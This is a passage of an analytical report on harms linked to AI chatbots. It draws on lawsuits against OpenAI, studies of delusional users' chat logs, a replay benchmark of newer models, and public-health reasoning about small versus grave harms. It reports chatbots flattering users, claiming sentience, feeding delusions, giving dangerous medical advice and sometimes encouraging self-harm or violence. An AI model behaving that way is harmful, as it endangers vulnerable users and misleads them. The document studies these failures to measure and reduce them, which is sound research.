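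The clearest case that began in an unusual situation is that of the man with bipolar disorder. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, he brought intense delusions to ChatGPT and alleges that it drove him further into them. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes what appears to be the same suit, which also alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic behaviour. Even by his own account, the chatbot worsened an illness he already had.

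In two of the lawsuits, the alleged harm began with medical advice rather than a slow descent into delusion. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, a woman's parents allege that the chatbot planned her gradual withdrawal from the drug that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, that allegedly led a man to put off seeing a doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a third suit, in which a man blames his breakdown on ChatGPT's advice about treatment.

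If these allegations are true, the chatbot made the same kind of mistake as when it sent people to a defunct pensions service. It answered a practical question badly, and the person acted on the answer. The outcome was worse because the question concerned a dangerous condition. These cases support the view that the everyday errors behind small harms can also do serious damage.

The person harmed may also never have used the chatbot. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive and then helped her plan to kill him. Anthropic's study found milder cases in Claude conversations, where users came to suspect relatives of conspiring against them.

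### Who gets to court

A chatbot user can sue successfully only if the injury is serious enough for the award to cover the cost of the case. In the first eight ChatGPT suits in the Superior Court of California, the lawyers expected to question at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath. If each of those 60 sessions cost $10,000, the total would be $600,000, or $75,000 per case. A lawyer working for a third of the award would need to win $225,000 to cover that expense alone. Minor harms, such as a quarrel with a sister or a wasted afternoon, will therefore not lead to such cases.

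The conversations must also survive, and someone must be able to read them. A mother who sued in June 2026 says her daughter confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026). If a user deleted their chats or used a temporary mode, their family would have little to show a lawyer.

The defendant needs enough money to pay, which favours suits against large companies over small makers of companion apps and rules out most cases in which someone ran a free model on their own computer. ChatGPT's prominence in the courts therefore reflects OpenAI's wealth and popularity as well as how ChatGPT behaves. The petition cites a report that about 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT.

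Finally, a suit needs a lawyer willing to bring it. The same two groups brought seven of the first eight suits against OpenAI, and they argue that its chatbot's design makes users dependent. The case of a healthy teenager who began with homework supports that argument better than that of a man who was already psychotic, because the company can't blame an illness as easily. The suits therefore probably overstate the share of grave cases that begin in ordinary use. Some suits still involve people who were already ill, because a company can be liable for making them worse, as the man with bipolar disorder alleges.

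Because of these conditions, lawsuits tend to involve different people than hospital studies do. A psychiatrist who searches patient records will find mostly people who were ill enough to need care, many of them before they used a chatbot, while a lawyer looks for people whose earlier health makes the chatbot's contribution easier to prove. The two professions therefore have very different impressions of how these cases start.

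### What states can argue

A state can sue without finding a victim who meets all those conditions. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. To win on that point, a state has to show that the company misled consumers, which is usually easier than proving what caused one person's death.

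This lets the states include harms that rarely appear in private suits. Besides violence, suicide and delusions, the states mention poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data. Montana also sued under its privacy law. The Florida Attorney General, who brought a similar case in June, emphasises the number of people exposed, with millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13.

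The state suits still concentrate on physical injuries, which make stronger examples in court. The complaints also list possible harms without measuring how common they are. Poor tax advice appears alongside suicide, but no one has counted how many people paid the wrong tax because of ChatGPT. The states may obtain internal data from OpenAI as the cases proceed, and that data could be more useful than the complaints.

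### Nineteen people's chat logs

Chat logs let researchers check how a case developed without relying on quotations chosen by either side. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, according to them or their families. Some answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that chatbots harmed them.

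The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user demonstrates delusional thinking" or "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient". A language model then applied the codes to every message. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so we can't tell from the study what share of harmed users become delusional.

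The one-paragraph case summaries give some idea of how each case began. The next table sorts the 19 cases by the earliest activity mentioned in each summary.

| Earliest activity mentioned | Cases |
|---|---|
| Writing or discussing fiction, physics, inventions or careers | 6 |
| Philosophy or whether AI is conscious | 3 |
| Mental health, trauma or personal problems | 3 |
| Sexual role-play or private rituals with the chatbot | 2 |
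| Unclear or mixed | 5 |

One user asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. A third discussed physics, came to believe they had found a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. These cases support the idea that delusions can grow out of ordinary tasks, but they make up only about a third of the total. The summaries describe the main conversations rather than each person's first use, so the share that began with ordinary tasks could be higher.

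Most of these people had also used ChatGPT for a long time. The eleven logs with dates span 346 to 1,006 days, with a median of 583, so they may include many months of ordinary use before anything went wrong. Even in conversations with people who became delusional, the model labeled only 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking.

More than 70% of the chatbots' replies showed at least one kind of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point and expressed friendship or love for it.

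Some of these figures are less striking than they look. The sycophancy category includes restating what the user has just said, which chatbots do in many harmless conversations, and the researchers had no comparison group of unharmed users. In a check on 280 randomly chosen messages, the model flagged 49, almost twice the 25 flagged by a majority of human coders. If the same ratio held for every code, the percentages would be about twice as high as they should be.

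Moore and colleagues read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and kept only the genuine ones, which left 69 about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence. Within the next few messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of the suicide and self-harm cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven. In the cases about violence, it discouraged violence in 16.7% and encouraged it in a third. (Elsewhere the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently a mix-up of the two figures.) One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

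### Does affection prolong a conversation?

Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to be longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient. These associations don't establish that affectionate chatbots keep people talking, though that is one possible explanation.

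But Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position in a conversation. A message at the halfway point has 500 messages after it in a conversation of 1,000, but only 50 in a conversation of 100. The comparison therefore shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. That would also be true if people who were already attached to the chatbot talked to it for longer. The researchers accept that romantic messages could lead to longer conversations, or the other way round.

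Conversation length is also a poor way to find these users. One conversation had 5,067 messages, but half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 or fewer. One user accounted for 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, across 984 conversations. A developer who looked only for very long conversations would miss much of what happened to that user, and one who studied each conversation separately would see hundreds of mostly short exchanges.

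### Replaying the conversations to newer models

Four in five conversations in the logs were with GPT‑4o, so the logs alone can't show whether newer chatbots behave the same way. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with 589 excerpts from 18 people's logs. Each test gave a newer model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and asked it for the next reply. That reply was left out of later tests, so it never changed what the user wrote. Another model judged the replies.

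The original chatbots scored very badly, but the researchers had chosen excerpts in which something had gone wrong. Running GPT‑4o again on the same excerpts gives a fairer comparison.

| Share of replies showing | Original chatbots | GPT‑4o, run again | GPT‑5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or friendly attachment and similar | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
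| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Help with self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Delusional content falls by about 71 percentage points from the first column to the last. About half of that drop appears when GPT‑4o gets a second try, so that half can't be due to better models. Some of it arises because the examples were chosen for being bad, as in OpenAI's own tests. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories of earlier chats that made them worse. If so, the test understates the danger in real use.

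The remaining improvement, from 50.3% to 15.6%, is still large. Other companies' models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1% of its replies and one version of Grok 4.20 in about 70%, both higher than GPT‑4o. Newer or larger models from the same company were not always better. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 showed more signs of attachment (27.0%) than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%).

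The test also provides better evidence than the logs about the effect of conversation length. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Because each test asked for only one reply, the increase can't be explained by the model having more opportunities to fail in a longer conversation. Extra context also increased delusional content and attachment, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the excerpt. It had no clear effect on sycophancy or on help with harm.

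This supports the claim that the same question from the same user gets a more dangerous answer late in a troubled conversation. It doesn't show that every long conversation is risky, because all the added messages came from people who had become delusional. A newer model also might not have let the conversation get so far, for example if GPT‑5.4 had challenged the physics enthusiast on the first day.

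### The 185 accounts

The Human Line Project also collected written accounts through its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, received between August 2025 and February 2026. People described their own experience in 95 accounts, and relatives, partners, friends or others described someone else's in 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account.

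Of the accounts, 102 (55.1%) clearly described delusions. In 50 of those 102 (49.0%), the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The chatbot didn't necessarily disagree in the other 52, since the writers may have left out its replies or, if they were relatives, may never have seen them. Nearly half of the people with delusions believed that the AI was conscious.

The most common reasons for using a chatbot were companionship (20.0%), creative work or leisure (19.5%), emotional support (18.4%), and work or education (16.2%). The median length of use was 12 months, though only 64 accounts gave one. Symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the 84 accounts that mentioned their length. The two figures come from different sets of people, but they suggest that many had used a chatbot for some months before they became ill. That pattern would appear if the harm grew out of earlier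 use, but also if an illness happened to begin while the person was a regular user.

Users and relatives gave very different accounts. The percentages in the first four rows below were calculated from the totals and gaps that Morrin and colleagues published.

| Mentioned in the account | By users themselves | By relatives and others |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight into being ill | 22% | 60% |
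| Breakdown of a relationship | 19% | 48% |
| First episode of a mental illness suspected | 32% | 59% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |

The illness itself probably explains some of the gap. A person who is still convinced that an AI is sending them messages will not report a loss of insight, but their wife might. Relatives may also be more likely to write in about the worst cases, and only they could report the four deaths by suicide. The questions matter too, because the form for relatives asked directly whether the person had become isolated and listed isolation again among the harms to tick.

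The last row is the most relevant to how severe harm begins. Across all 185 accounts, 32.4% mention an earlier mental illness, but the true share is probably higher because the form for relatives didn't ask about diagnoses. The 9% in relatives' accounts covers only cases where the relative happened to mention one. Among people who wrote about themselves, more than half had a psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8% had a psychotic disorder. Many were therefore vulnerable in some way, but few already had the kind of illness that usually comes with delusions.

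The accounts, logs and lawsuits are not independent. The Human Line Project supplied the accounts and some of the logs, and its founder co-wrote the study of accounts. Allan Brooks, who brought one of the November 2025 suits, helped put Moore and colleagues in touch with participants. The replay test reuses the same logs. So when these sources report that chatbots flattered people into believing they had made great discoveries, some of the reports may be about the same people.

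### A path without a probability

Suppose that 60 of every 100 gravely harmed users began with ordinary tasks and 40 arrived in distress or already delusional. This split is generous to the idea that grave harm grows out of ordinary use. Even so, it wouldn't show that ordinary tasks are the more dangerous way to begin, because almost everyone begins with them. The next table assumes a million users, of whom 95% began with ordinary tasks and 100 were gravely harmed.

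| How use began | Users | Gravely harmed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 950,000 | 60 | 1 in 15,800 |
| Distress or delusions | 50,000 | 40 | 1 in 1,250 |

On these invented figures, most severe cases begin in ordinary use, yet someone who arrives in distress is nearly 13 times as likely to be harmed. People who say the danger lies in rare situations and people who say it grows out of everyday use could both cite the same 100 cases. Lawsuits, logs and accounts cover only the third column, because everyone in them was harmed. Calculating the risk also requires the second column, which these sources can't supply.

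The same problem affects every later step. Adam Raine went from using ChatGPT for homework to confiding in it, and then to spending hours a day with it. Plenty of teenagers presumably confide in a chatbot and come to no harm, and most of the very heavy users whom Phang and colleagues studied showed few emotional cues. Each step seems to lead to the next when traced back from a death, but at every step most users go no further, and these sources include none of those users.

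A comparison group would help a good deal. Researchers could match each harmed user with an unharmed user of the same age who began using the same chatbot in the same month, then code both sets of logs the same way. If 80 of 100 harmed users had moved from practical tasks to confiding in the chatbot, compared with 20 of 100 unharmed users, the odds of having done so would be 16 times as high in the harmed group ((80 ÷ 20) ÷ (20 ÷ 80)). For a rare harm, that ratio is close to how many times higher the risk is among users who confide, though it would not show that confiding caused the harm. Some of the comparisons could come from chat histories that ordinary users have already donated to researchers.

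The path from ordinary use to severe harm suggests what a safeguard should track, even if we don't know how likely that path is. A system that classified users at sign-up would have classed Adam Raine as a student seeking homework help, but one that followed him over time could have detected the rise in his flagged messages from two or three a week to more than 20. Before relying on such a system, OpenAI would need to count how many other users show a similar rise but come to no harm, since each of them would be a false alarm.

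## Whether many small harms outweigh a few grave ones

Even if OpenAI made that count, and also knew how many users ChatGPT had misled about pensions or talked out of an apology, people could still disagree about where most of the harm lies. The total depends on how bad each harm is as well as how often it happens, and the most common harms are mostly slight while the gravest are rare. Public health researchers have argued about the same problem for forty years.

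### Rose's argument from public health

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In one of his examples, mothers aged 45 or over were about 50 times as likely as mothers under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%.

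Researchers call this pattern the prevention paradox, because protecting only the people at highest risk would not prevent most cases. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* applies it to suicide, and *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) makes a similar argument about chatbots. Even a modest risk per conversation matters when millions of people bring emotional problems to chatbots.

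Whether high-risk users account for most cases depends on how many of them there are and how much greater their risk is. If they make up a share p of all users, they account for most cases only if their risk is more than (1 − p) ÷ p times everyone else's. That means more than nine times the risk if they are 10% of users, and more than 99 times if they are 1%.

*Associations between heavy episodic drinking and alcohol related injuries* (Rossow, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2013) compared injured patients at an Oslo hospital with drinkers in the general population. The 6.6% of drinkers who got drunk at least several times a month had about ten times the injury risk of other drinkers and accounted for 41.6% of alcohol-related injuries. To account for most of them, they would have needed 14 times the risk of other drinkers.

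In that study, risk rose roughly in a straight line with the frequency of drunkenness. When risk rises this way, most of the harm tends to fall on the moderate majority, because together they have most of the drunken evenings. If risk curves steeply upwards, heavy users can suffer most of the harm, as *Gambling consumption and harm* points out. For example, if 90 people use a chatbot for one hour a day and ten use it for five, the ten heavy users suffer 36% of the harm when risk grows in proportion to hours, 74% when it grows with the square of hours, and 93% when it grows with the cube.

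Nobody has measured this curve for injuries linked to chatbots. In simulated conversations with nine chatbots, *A clinically validated framework* found that risk typically built up over several exchanges. In the replay test on delusional users' logs, a longer history also made some replies more dangerous. Both results hint at an upward curve within troubled conversations, but they don't show how risk varies between light and heavy users.

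In Finland, the paradox held even for deaths. *Alcohol and the preventive paradox* (Poikolainen, Paljarvi and Mäkelä, 2007) linked Finnish surveys to hospital and death records. Among men, 64% of alcohol-related deaths occurred in the 90% who drank less. Among women, the figure was 93%.

But the answer also depends on what researchers count. Stockwell, Hawks and colleagues (1996), in *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems*, showed that the paradox disappears if researchers measure how much people drank on the day they came to harm instead of their average drinking. Many of the people harmed were moderate drinkers who had drunk heavily that day. Similarly, a person who normally asks a chatbot for recipes might come to harm during one long night after a break-up. That case supports the second view, that most harm comes from everyday use, if researchers count by user,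 but it supports the third, that harm clusters in personal, long and heavy use, if they count by conversation.

### A break-even point for Claude

Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 60 Claude conversations has mild potential for distorted beliefs and about 1 in 1,300 has severe potential, or about 22 mild conversations for each severe one. If both kinds lead to harm equally often, the severe conversations do more total harm only if the average severe harm is more than 22 times as bad as the average mild one. By the same calculation, the threshold is 30 times for distorted value judgments and nearly 130 times for distorted actions.

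A factor of 22 seems easy to reach when the comparison is between a delusion about a government plot and an uncorrected statistic. But the two kinds probably don't lead to harm equally often. The general formula is

break-even severity = 22 × (share of mild conversations that cause harm ÷ share of severe conversations that cause harm).

The next table tries some invented shares.

| Mild conversations that cause harm | Severe conversations that cause harm | How many times worse a severe harm must be |
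|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 220 |

In the third row, severe conversations outweigh mild ones even if each harm they cause is smaller than a mild one. The last row could be realistic if most users in severe conversations already held the delusion and would have kept it without the chatbot, whereas a wrong statistic is usually new to the reader.

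The break-even point varies a thousandfold across these rows. No published figure narrows the range, because Sharma and colleagues didn't check mild conversations for actual distortion.

Comparing only the two extremes also leaves out moderate conversations, which occur at a rate of about 1 in 245. If all three levels lead to harm equally often, and moderate and severe harms are 5 and 25 times as bad as mild ones, then mild conversations account for 30% of the total harm, moderate ones for 36% and severe ones for 34%. The largest share could therefore come from moderate harms, such as a user acting on a questionable belief about their partner.

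### How health statistics weigh unlike harms

Health statisticians compare very different conditions by giving each a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. They multiply the weight by how long the condition lasts to get the healthy time lost. For a death, they count the years the person would otherwise have lived. One way to find a weight is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good to them as ten years with the condition. An answer of nine years gives a weight of 0.1.

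Gambling is probably the closest parallel to chatbots, since many people do it and most come to little or no harm. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) reports harm weights from the Australian state of Victoria of 0.44 for problem gamblers, 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.13 for low-risk gamblers. By these weights, a problem gambler is harmed only about 3.4 times as much as a low-risk one, and there are many more low-risk gamblers. Blackman and colleagues, cited in the same paper, used well-being scores and attributed 46% of the harm to low-risk gamblers and only 15% to problem gamblers.

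Critics of this research, including Delfabbro and King, object that anyone can confirm the prevention paradox by setting the threshold for harm low enough. Browne and colleagues accept that thresholds can mislead, and prefer to measure losses of well-being on a continuous scale. That avoids an arbitrary threshold, but a small error in the weight for low-risk gamblers still changes the total a great deal because there are so many of them. The objection also applies to chatbots. If every uncorrected statistic counts as a harm, everyday use will be the largest source of harm almost by definition.

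A rough calculation for ChatGPT shows which numbers matter most. It assumes that a mild harm means losing 1% of one healthy day (about a quarter of an hour), a psychotic episode means losing half of every day for 90 days, and the death of a teenager means losing 60 years. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages make up 500 million conversations, assuming five messages in each. If these conversations had mild potential to distort beliefs as often as Claude's do, there would be about 3 billion such conversations a year. The table's rate of psychosis is Scott Alexander's strict estimate of one case per 100,000 people a year. Its number of deaths is invented.

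| Harm | Cases a year | Healthy days lost per case | Total days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, if 10% of mild conversations cause harm | 304 million | 0.01 | 3.0 million |
| Mild, if 1% do | 30 million | 0.01 | 0.3 million |
| Psychosis | 8,000 | 45 | 0.36 million |
| Death | 100 | 21,900 | 2.2 million |

The mild harms outweigh the psychosis and the deaths together if 10% of mild conversations cause harm, but are smaller than either if only 1% do. Duration matters just as much, because a false belief that lowers someone's well-being for a month does 30 times as much harm as one that lowers it for a day. The flattery experiments measured people only straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether a day or a month is closer to the truth.

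### Can trivial losses add up to a death?

Many people would reject this table whatever numbers went into it, because it treats 2.2 million lost quarter-hours as equal to a teenager's life. They would say that no number of trivial losses can outweigh a death.

In a well-known example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. The viewers' combined disappointment may be enormous, but no one person experiences all of it.

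The usual reply is that we already accept such trade-offs. Lower speed limits would save lives and delay each driver by only a few minutes, yet hardly anyone wants all cars limited to walking pace. The philosopher Alastair Norcross has used speed limits to argue that enough small losses can outweigh a death. Developers, too, usually choose between designs that slightly change the risk for everyone, rather than between one known person's life and other people's convenience. A user might reasonably accept a very small risk in return for a useful chatbot.

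The reply is weaker when users don't know about the risk. Drivers know that roads are dangerous, but a teenager who opens a chatbot for homework help has hardly agreed to take a risk.

A compromise is to weigh smaller harms against a death only if they are serious in themselves, such as the loss of a marriage or a person's savings. Wasted quarter-hours would then not count. The second view could still be right under this rule, but it would have to rely on everyday errors with serious results, such as advice that delays medical treatment. It is unclear how many of the financial losses in Uswitch's survey would qualify, since their size is unknown.

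The objection is more about which harms to prevent first than about where harm arises. Someone who accepts it could agree that everyday use causes more lost time in total and still want OpenAI to focus on preventing suicides first.

### Subtracting the harm that chatbots prevent

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis must consider net harm, which is the harm AI causes minus the harm it avoids by displacing other causes. Suppose a million people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and it makes 1,000 of them worse but prevents 3,000 others from getting worse. These conversations would be among the most harmful if we counted only the harm caused, yet they would leave 2,000 fewer people worse off.

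The real numbers are unknown, but there are reports of both benefit and harm. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper about chatbots and mental illness, cites users who describe benefits, including fewer suicidal thoughts, as well as growing evidence of harm. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) treats reducing harm and promoting well-being as parts of the same task. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all might spare the 1,000 people in the example, but it would leave the 3,000 without its help.

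As with the benefits of everyday use, this doesn't change where the harm arises. But the net count matters when deciding whether a remedy would help, because remedies have side effects too. *A clinically validated framework* warns that making a chatbot more empathetic to reduce the risk of it enabling harm might also make users more dependent on it.

Rose described a large trial in which a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Most people who took it had little to gain, so even a small risk was too much. A change to every ChatGPT conversation would likewise have to be almost free of side effects, while a safeguard for people in crisis could justify larger ones. A developer might therefore do more good by concentrating on a high-risk group, even if most harm occurred outside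 it. According to *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, the best strategy depends partly on how likely each approach is to achieve its intended reduction.

### A study that could settle the factual part

Researchers could measure most of the missing numbers, though doing so wouldn't settle the ethical dispute. They would need to start with a random sample of users because, as the American non-profit Center for Humane Technology points out, people who are eager to share their transcripts may not be typical.

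A random sample of 10,000 users would be large enough to measure common harms such as quarrels or bad purchases, but far too small to measure psychosis. If there were one case per 100,000 people a year, researchers would expect to find only a tenth of a case in the sample, and even if they found none, the true rate could plausibly be 30 times as high. They would need to look for grave cases separately, in hospital and coroners' records, and compare each person harmed with similar users who were not.

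They would also need to follow people for long enough to see what happened to them, which is difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) responded, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. If 24 of the original participants had suffered serious harm and only two of them had answered the second survey, the harm would have looked less than a quarter as common as it was. The researchers corrected statistically for dropouts, but any correction depends on assumptions about why people left.

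To connect injuries with conversations, participants would have to let researchers link their chat logs to questionnaires and, ideally, medical records. Parts of this already exist:

- Sehgal (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, linked the conversations of 766 people to a depression questionnaire. People with more symptoms talked more about loneliness and sought more support, but this doesn't show whether ChatGPT affected their symptoms.
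- *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks with their consent. It asked about grandiosity, which could help detect emerging delusions. But it included only people who completed the questionnaires at both the beginning and the end, so anyone who got worse and left early is missing.
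- Phang and colleagues' project, which MIT Media Lab's *Affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarises, linked ChatGPT use to survey answers, but its experiment lasted only four weeks.

A comparison group matters because simple surveys can mislead. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 20,847 people. Those who used chatbots daily for personal reasons were more likely to have at least moderate symptoms of depression, according to MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds*. HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression* reports that another team used repeated surveys to imitate a randomised trial and found no evidence that regular AI use causes depression. Both results could be right if people who are already depressed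 turn to chatbots more often. The second team also warned that an average effect near zero doesn't rule out harm to vulnerable groups.

Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Likewise, if every popular chatbot flatters its users, comparing harmed users with unharmed ones will show who is vulnerable but not what flattery does. Researchers could measure the effect of flattery by randomly assigning people to versions of the same chatbot that flatter more or less. Nobody would have to go without a chatbot, and any lasting difference between the groups would be due to the version they used.

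Companies would have to use the same definitions. OpenAI publishes shares of weekly users and messages, while Anthropic publishes shares of conversations. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave their classifiers so that other companies can measure the same things. Companies would also need a shared set of conversations labelled by people, because a classifier may make more errors on one chatbot's replies than on another's.

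Finally, companies should report near misses, such as when a chatbot tells someone to stop taking a vital medicine and a pharmacist steps in. Near misses are probably much more common than deaths and could reveal the same failures sooner. Current laws hardly cover them. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. California's law covers only catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control at a few developers, as will New York's from 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

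The three views predict different results from such a study.

| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Grave harm falls almost entirely on people who were already in crisis, and other users do as well with either version | Serious harm is confined to rare situations |
| Light users do slightly worse with the more flattering version, the effect lasts, and their combined loss exceeds that of heavy users | Most harm comes from everyday use |
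| Harm rises steeply with hours of use or personal conversations, even among people who were well at the start | Harm clusters in personal, long and heavy use |

A mixed result is quite likely. For example, heavy users might suffer most of the psychotic episodes while light users make most of the bad decisions. The answer would then depend on the severity weights again.

No study with all these features appears to be under way. Anthropic names user interviews, analysis across several sessions and randomised trials as useful future work, but has not announced a study combining them.
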